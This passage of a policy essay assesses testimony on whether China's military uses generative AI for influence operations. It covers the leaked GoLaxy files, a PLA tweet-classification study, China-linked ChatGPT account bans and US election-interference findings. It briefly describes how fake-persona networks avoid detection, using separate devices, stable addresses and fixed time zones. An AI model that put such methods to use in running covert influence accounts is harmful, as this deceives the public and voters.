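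The claim is still reasonable as a forecast, because trying a language model costs so little that some unit will probably do it without a decision by senior leaders. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also suggested that officials may fund influence work even when it is ineffective, because they believe Xi Jinping wants it. The testimony presents the claim as settled, however, when its own evidence left the question open.

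### The early cases

Beauchamp-Mustafaga pointed to three cases in which Chinese actors, either unidentified or outside the military, seemed to have started using generative AI. Microsoft reported the first in September 2023. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, reported the second that December and named it "Shadow Play". Taiwanese officials described the third just before the January 2024 election.

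| Case | Use of AI | Link to China | Link to the PLA | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Generated images, from about March 2023 | Suspected Chinese accounts, no agency named | None | More engagement from real users than before |
| Shadow Play | Thumbnails and voiceovers for YouTube video essays | Pro-China and anti-American content, no agency named | None | About 120 million views by December 2023 |
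| Videos attacking President Tsai Ing-wen | Voiceovers and fake hosts | Officials blamed the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian spy agency | None | Little traction |

Shadow Play reached by far the most people, and ASPI ranked it among the most successful China-related operations ever seen on social media. But its views don't show that it changed anyone's mind or that the synthetic voices attracted viewers. The campaign against Tsai, which had the firmest attribution, was the least successful. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought Microsoft had probably seen small-scale experimentation.

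He then suggested that generative AI might partly explain why Chinese operations had become more effective. The timing only weakly supports this. His main evidence of improvement was an ASPI review from April 2023, but Microsoft first noticed generated images in about March 2023, so most of the activity ASPI reviewed must have happened without such images.

The cases also provide little evidence about the PLA by analogy. Beauchamp-Mustafaga assumed that the PLA was a relatively high performer among the party-state actors, partly because outsiders rarely attribute operations to it. But so few attributions could also mean that the PLA runs few operations.

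### Generative AI for military intelligence

There is better evidence of PLA interest in using generative AI for intelligence work. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry were probably prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks because general-purpose models had limits. PLA writers hoped that such models would help to collect and analyse intelligence and support commanders' decisions. The company also warned in its report, *Artificial Eyes*, that models trained to follow party ideology could make the PLA's analysis less objective, another instance of the political-control problem.

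This weakens the idea that the PLA has turned away from generative AI altogether, but it doesn't show that the PLA uses the technology to persuade anyone. A model that can summarise what Taiwanese voters are angry about is useful to a propagandist, but reading posts is a different activity from writing them under false names. The PLA as a whole also still has trouble getting AI into working use, which fits slow adoption better than rejection. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) singles out integration as the key to the PLA's goals.

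### GoLaxy and Taiwan's elections

Evidence of PLA involvement should appear first in Taiwan. Taiwan's government blamed the PLA for interference in the 2018 local elections, before tools like ChatGPT existed, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga called the effect of that campaign "very uncertain". He cited evidence that China's overall efforts in 2020 achieved minimal results. The 2024 election is much better documented because of a leak from a company called GoLaxy.

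A research institute under the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a national security adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to a cache of Chinese PDFs. The 399 pages were internal GoLaxy documents, apparently leaked by an employee unhappy with pay and working conditions. Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson revealed them that August, and Vanderbilt has since published the archive as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

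GoLaxy's main product is the "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. The company claims the system can follow political events, identify targets, write content with AI and send it out through hundreds of fake accounts run from one dashboard. Taipei Times (2026) reports that GoLaxy's Taiwan database holds detailed files on 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island. In one week at the end of November 2023, GoLaxy tracked 634,448 posts and replies about the coming election. In December it recommended messages to exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters.

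Sources disagree on how much of GoLaxy's work was AI-driven propaganda rather than monitoring and advice. Goldstein and Benson called such propaganda "operational". The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) was more cautious, reporting that the documents don't make clear whether GoLaxy ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. News reports also differ on whether one of the central projects was carried out. Taipei Times writes that the company created at least 100 virtual characters who could chat in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hoklo and English, while The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes them as planned. Doublethink Lab, the Taipei research group that analysed the files, confidently attributed only four social media accounts to GoLaxy.

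Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of the Chinese industry that monitors and manipulates public opinion for officials, also finds that the industry's products are less advanced than advertised. The accounts in the files were at an early stage, fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing, and most products still depend on human operators. GoLaxy has since added models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its public platform. DeepSeek's R1, which many such firms now build on, was released only in January 2025, so it can't have played any part in Taiwan's 2024 election. Most of the dated documents in the files come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they can't show what anyone did in the local elections of November 2026.

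The documents also show that GoLaxy struggled to create convincing accounts on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, it gave each persona its own device, a stable internet address and a fixed time zone, all of which make each additional account more expensive. RAND had expected the cost of adding accounts to stay low once the system existed. That may be true of writing the posts, but GoLaxy's experience suggests that the accounts themselves cost more to add than RAND expected.

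There is little evidence that Chinese influence operations have had much effect. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's COVID policies. This seems to have made little difference, since public opposition eventually forced Beijing to abandon the policies. In 2024, the Democratic Progressive Party kept Taiwan's presidency but came out of the election weaker, and former officials and experts disagree about whether Chinese operations contributed.

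GoLaxy's link to the Chinese state is much firmer. According to the documents, the company has worked for the Ministry of State Security, and former American officials told The New York Times that US spy agencies had information confirming this. GoLaxy calls itself "purely independent" and denies running a bot network or doing election work. After the newspaper contacted GoLaxy, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website.

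### The link to Base 311

The closest public link between the PLA's influence operations and AI is one entry in these files. The Online Citizen reports that a project overview on page 379 lists Unit 61716, better known as Base 311, among GoLaxy's active clients. The list also includes the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission and two civilian bodies, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Taiwan Affairs Office.

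The client list connects Base 311, the one PLA unit known to specialise in influence, with GoLaxy, a company that sells AI propaganda tools and collects data on Taiwan's voters. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no such evidence when he testified in February 2024. But the list is GoLaxy's own, and companies have reason to make their client lists look impressive. The list also doesn't show what Base 311 bought. GoLaxy sells monitoring too, which a unit that has spent decades broadcasting to Taiwan would want with or without automated posting. Nobody has publicly shown the PLA running an AI-driven influence operation, against Taiwan or anyone else.

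GoLaxy is one of several possible suppliers. Ohlberg finds that Beijing TRS Information Technology, which sells software for managing online commentators, lists several defence-related units as customers. Another company, Eefung, runs a joint data-processing centre with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. A third, Anting, works on autonomous systems for intervening on social media, including X, with the Harbin Institute of Technology, a civilian university with a large role in defence research.

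If the PLA buys these tools, Beauchamp-Mustafaga's one clue is much weaker evidence. In 2018, Base 311's engineers proposed buying or leasing outside technology, and a unit that does this doesn't need to publish its own research. The evidence would be in contracts, but Ohlberg notes that Chinese military and intelligence units typically don't disclose the details of theirs, unlike the hospitals and tax offices that buy from the same industry.

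## US elections and the policy recommendations

Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified nine months before the 2024 presidential election and warned the Commission that China might interfere in it. He reasoned that capability and intent together make a threat, and he thought China had both. As evidence of intent, he cited US intelligence findings on earlier elections and a study in which PLA researchers analysed American politicians' tweets.

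### What US intelligence had found

According to US intelligence agencies, China considered trying to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election but held back because it thought the risk of getting caught was too great. For the 2022 midterms, the agencies had "high confidence" that China had "tacitly approved" efforts to influence a handful of races involving both parties, as Lillis reported in *China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all tried to meddle*. Their explanation, according to CBS News' *China showed "greater willingness" to influence U.S. midterm elections in 2022*, was that Chinese officials thought they were under less scrutiny in a midterm year and expected milder retaliation from the Biden administration than they had feared in 2020. The officials also expected Congress to stay hostile whichever party won it, which may be why they picked individual races instead of a side.

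Tacit approval is much weaker than an order, and the agencies knew of no foreign leader who had ordered anything like Russia's 2016 campaign. They wrote that Chinese intelligence officers, diplomats and "other influence actors" probably saw election work as consistent with standing guidance to counter politicians viewed as anti-China and support those viewed as pro-China. The passage doesn't name the PLA, which may be among the "other influence actors". The agencies' next annual threat assessment, dated four days after the hearing, was more specific about one operator. According to GovConExec's summary, a Chinese propaganda unit allegedly used TikTok to target candidates of both parties in 2022.

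Beauchamp-Mustafaga's only evidence of earlier PLA involvement in American elections is in a footnote. The footnote cites press reports from 1998 and 1999 about Chinese money for Democrats, which did not involve social media.

### The 2021 study of American politicians

Beauchamp-Mustafaga's main link between the PLA and present-day elections was a study by Chang, Wang and Zhang (2021), *Polarity Analysis of Dynamic Political Sentiments from Tweets with Deep Learning Method*. Two of the researchers worked at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the third in the Strategic Support Force's space department. They trained several deep learning models on tweets from 21 American politicians, sorted into four factions. Their best model was a version of BERT, a Google language model that classifies text rather than writing it. They applied the models to 20 sitting senators and governors,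 and intelligence analysts checked the results. The researchers reported an accuracy of 80.66%, about eight points better than an older kind of neural network, and a 75% success rate in judging political leanings.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga concluded that the work seemed intended to find politicians China could support or oppose. He called it the first open-source evidence that party-state actors might use social media to choose candidates for election interference. In his written testimony he described it as probably a "proof of concept", but when he spoke he said it suggested that some in the PLA were "already using" social media this way.

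The researchers themselves described a way to help intelligence analysts work out where American politics and US-China relations were heading. Any government that deals with Washington wants to know that, even if it has no plans to interfere.

The four factions also make it doubtful that the research predicted politicians' favourability towards China, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the Commission. They seem to follow each politician's relationship with Donald Trump more than any view of China. One faction consists of Trump and five of his senior officials, including Mike Pompeo and John Bolton, both hawks on China, and Steven Mnuchin, who favoured a trade deal. The "direct competitors" are Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders, Nancy Pelosi and Adam Schiff. The other two factions are a "moderate opposition" and a group of "objective moderates" that includes Kamala Harris and Elizabeth Warren. Sample tweets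 in the article deal with pandemic scams, tax reform and Trump's former campaign manager. A model trained on such material could detect that a senator sounds like Trump's opponents but still be poor at predicting how that senator would vote on China.

The choice of governors gives his reading some support, because US intelligence had reported that Beijing was working harder on state and local officials, whom it thought more pliable than federal ones. Chang and colleagues said they had also analysed 75 members of Congress and 39 governors. Software could help sort hundreds of lesser-known politicians, whose views on China are harder to learn than a famous senator's. Officials with standing guidance to help friends and hurt critics would find such a list useful. The study is therefore good evidence that PLA researchers were cataloguing American politicians, but much weaker evidence that anyone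 meant to use the results in an election.

### What Chinese operators did next

In October 2024, US officials told reporters that China, Russia and Cuba were supporting or denigrating candidates in congressional, state and local races (The Washington Times, 2024). An intelligence memo declassified that month, *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024*, judged that China wanted to denigrate American democracy without seeming to interfere in the presidential race, but might be more willing to meddle in certain congressional races. About two weeks before the vote, Microsoft reported that the Spamouflage network had attacked Republicans critical of China, including Marsha Blackburn and Michael McCaul.

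Matishak (2026), citing anonymous sources, reports in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that the agencies' classified review found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the presidential race. The review did find that Beijing had targeted specific races. Beauchamp-Mustafaga was therefore right to expect the pattern of 2022 to continue, but the public findings do not mention the PLA or show that generative AI made the Chinese effort effective.

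OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described a more detailed case. OpenAI had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake accounts posted these on X with links to genuine news stories. The operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The second group produced cartoons and comments against US tariffs, with instructions to depict Trump but never Xi Jinping. Its operators used the vocabulary of China's police, but OpenAI could not identify their institution.

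The first group also had ChatGPT polish a work report about Facebook. The report recommended trustworthy personas with everyday lives, posts about lifestyle and current affairs, backup accounts, and paid advertising to extend their reach. This resembles the patient approach that Base 311's researchers described in 2018, except that the operators had a language model, which the researchers lacked.

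Even so, the campaigns reached almost nobody. OpenAI rated the tariff campaign Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. It stayed on one platform, and most of its posts drew little or no visible engagement. The data centre campaign did not spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts either. OpenAI has an interest in making the threat look serious, because it needs data centres and because a related network of fake accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data was compromised. It therefore had little reason to understate the campaigns' reach, although it sees only operators who use its models.

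Evidence on the November 2026 midterms is thinner. On 29 October, Cook (2026) wrote in *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* that public reporting had identified no visible Chinese activity aimed at them. The next day, the network analysis firm Graphika reported such activity. In *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, Tang (2026) describes accounts that posed as American voters and questioned the integrity of elections. Four accounts with a Spamouflage history amplified personas styled as Trump supporters. Another, with more than 200,000 followers, presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture while posting pro-China and divisive American content. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked that account or its owner had sold it.

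Darren Linvill, who has tracked Spamouflage at Clemson University, told Tang there was "no chance" of it swaying any real political conversation. He called the network "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" and thought it was better at harassing Chinese people abroad into silence. His assessment is some evidence against the forecast that generative AI would help China's propagandists pass convincingly as foreigners, since they had had access to capable models for more than three years by then. But analysts can only judge the fakes they catch, and Cook pointed to two channels that hardly anyone had studied: WeChat, which many Chinese-speaking Americans use, and the Chinese AI models that American developers build on.

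*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites sources who say Russia was the most aggressive foreign actor online before the midterms. The intelligence agencies' own assessment would come by 18 December if they take 45 days, as they did in 2022.

### The fifteen recommendations

Beauchamp-Mustafaga offered the Commission fifteen options under five headings.

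| Heading | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Risk reduction | Require platforms to label AI content and do more against fake accounts; invest in detecting AI content |
| Media literacy and government trustworthiness | Train federal employees to spot fake content; support the same skills among citizens; support watermarking, blockchain or similar ways to authenticate genuine media |
| Public reporting | Commit in advance to a declassified assessment of the 2024 election; publish a yearly report on foreign influence; call out Chinese operations more actively |
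| Diplomacy | Encourage Taiwan to share more information; help Taiwan teach other democracies; work with allies on responses; talk to China about AI-driven manipulation |
| Research | Fund work on Chinese influence strategy; review the net benefit of US information operations; study the influence risk of Chinese AI models |

In the Commission's annual report to Congress that November, the first recommendation was on a different subject, a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.

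### Labelling and detection

Commissioner Randall Schriver asked whether identifying AI content was technically simple, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga said it was not. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript, he thought "offense" had the advantage, especially at scale, because producing such content was much easier than detecting it. In his written testimony, he called the performance of existing detectors "inconsistent at best". He still wanted the government to invest in them for the long term, together with the platforms, which have the data and see new trends first. When Vice Chair Reva Price asked how much money this would take, he had no figure and said only that significant investment was worthwhile.

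His minimum version of labelling would have users mark their own AI content. Honest users might comply, but a covert operator has good reason not to, so the rule depends on detectors, which he said were falling behind. Labels also apply to content, whereas he and his RAND colleagues had argued that the real advance was in the fake personas that post it. A persona that chats about football for six months relies on short, ordinary posts, which are the hardest kind to identify as machine-written.

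The other half of the recommendation, on fake accounts, looks more useful. OpenAI could connect the data centre and tariff campaigns to China because it saw the prompts, which were in Chinese. It linked the accounts in the wider network by their behaviour, such as new accounts with few followers quoting the same post within hours of each other. X had apparently suspended those accounts on its own. Neither company had to prove that a particular sentence was machine-generated. But a model's developer can't see the prompts when operators run an open model on their own computers, and OpenAI had reported in February 2026 that China's "cyber special operations" emphasised doing this.

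Lawmakers have adopted parts of the labelling idea. A California law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms, from January 2027, to detect and display data about where content came from. China's rules go further and took effect sooner, in September 2025. They require AI services to mark what they generate and platforms to flag content that appears to be AI-made. These rules apply to services in China, so they don't protect Americans from accounts on X that pose as voters.

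Authenticating genuine media avoids the need to detect fakes. A government office signs its video, and anyone can check the signature. Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI back a common technical standard for this, C2PA, which attaches a signed record of origin to a file. The record is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips the data. The method suits official statements, the use Beauchamp-Mustafaga stressed most, and would matter in a crisis if a forged presidential address appeared. It can't help with fake personas posing as ordinary people, because they don't claim to be official.

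### Telling the public

Beauchamp-Mustafaga asked the government to commit, before the vote, to releasing a nonpartisan assessment of the 2024 election. He feared politicisation and thought the assessment of the 2022 midterms had been released too late. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, had completed the classified version within 45 days of the midterms but did not publish the assessment until December 2023 (ODNI 2023).

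The outcome for 2024 was worse, because the agencies finished their review in 2025 but in September 2026 the public still knew it only through Matishak's anonymous sources. Meanwhile, the government's account of the 2020 election became a political dispute. According to *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* from the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump alleged in a televised address in July 2026 that China had sought to influence that election. Newly declassified files added detail about Chinese collection of voter data but did not change the agencies' rejection of his claims about 2020, according to DiMolfetta's *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims* (2026). A fixed commitment to publish would have made it harder for any administration to release what suited it and hold back the rest.

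The proposal for a yearly report was no more successful, because the offices that might have written it have closed or shrunk. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had suggested either the intelligence agencies or the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda. Congress let the Center's authority lapse in December 2024, after Republicans accused it of encouraging the censorship of Americans. Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its smaller successor in April 2025 on the same grounds. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and in August Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced deep cuts to the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center.

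By October 2026, states and companies were reporting less federal help before the midterms (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*). In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, O'Neill (2026) doubted that American election security could adapt as fast as foreign capabilities were growing. Private firms such as Graphika, Microsoft and OpenAI now do much of the work of publicly exposing influence operations, using what they can see on their own products or on open platforms. They lack the intercepted communications and human sources that could show whether a network belongs to the Chinese police, a contractor or the PLA.

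Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledged that exposing more operations also draws attention to them. If a campaign has almost no audience, most people may first hear of it from the announcement. A regular report would reduce this problem by describing many small operations together and showing whether they were growing.

### Taiwan and Beijing

Taiwan's government knows more about Chinese influence operations than almost any other, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga wanted it to share more with the public and with other governments. He recommended that Washington encourage Taipei to publish a declassified report on Chinese influence efforts against its January 2024 election. Such a report is needed because Taipei accused the PLA over the 2018 elections without giving specific public evidence.

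Taiwan's National Security Bureau has since reported 2.16 million pieces of false or biased information from China in 2024, up from 1.33 million in 2023. Such totals can rise because China posts more or because the bureau searches more thoroughly, and they don't show who ran which accounts. Outsiders have learned more about methods from the leaked GoLaxy files.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga based his proposal for talks with Beijing on the "Global AI Governance Initiative", which China's foreign ministry published in October 2023. The initiative opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' affairs. He called this "a blatant lie" but still wanted to build an agreement on it. He thought China might well break such an agreement, but Washington could then publicly hold Beijing to its own words and would have a stronger case to put to allies. American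 negotiators would also give up little by accepting a position that China had already taken.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga was also sceptical of Xi's personal word. When Commissioner Kimberly Glas asked what the government could do immediately to protect the election, he mentioned a news report that Xi had twice promised Biden not to interfere. He recalled an earlier promise not to militarise the South China Sea, which he said Xi had made to Biden, though Xi made it beside Barack Obama in 2015. Even if Xi was sincere, he said, the rest of the party-state might not comply, because Xi does not manage everything day to day. He added that Chinese officials might define interference differently from Americans.

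All three doubts apply to the written agreement he wanted. An agreement could settle the definition, but publicly shaming a government for breaking it requires showing that the government did so, and attribution is the hardest part of this field. China's embassy told Tang in 2026 that the country "has never and will never interfere" in US elections. Without better public attribution, Beijing could also cite the agreement in its denials. The agreement would help most if the United States also restored its capacity to investigate and publish its findings.

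The Biden administration held one formal round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced a public commitment on influence operations, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga had already noticed were missing from the plans.

### Reviewing American operations

An agreement against AI-driven manipulation would also bind the United States. Beauchamp-Mustafaga wanted an independent review of whether American information efforts do more good than harm. He saw a risk that American activity was driving Chinese operations while bringing uncertain benefits, so he suggested asking whether the gains against one adversary outweighed any worse behaviour by others. He also wanted the review to cover whether the messages of individual military commands matched the Pentagon's stated priorities.

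Four months later, Reuters reported a case of the kind he had in mind. During the pandemic, the US military had secretly used fake social media accounts in the Philippines to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine, partly in retaliation for Chinese efforts to blame the United States for the virus. A review of net benefit would have had to weigh any influence Beijing lost against the harm to Filipinos who may have put off vaccination and the value of a documented American example to PLA authors.
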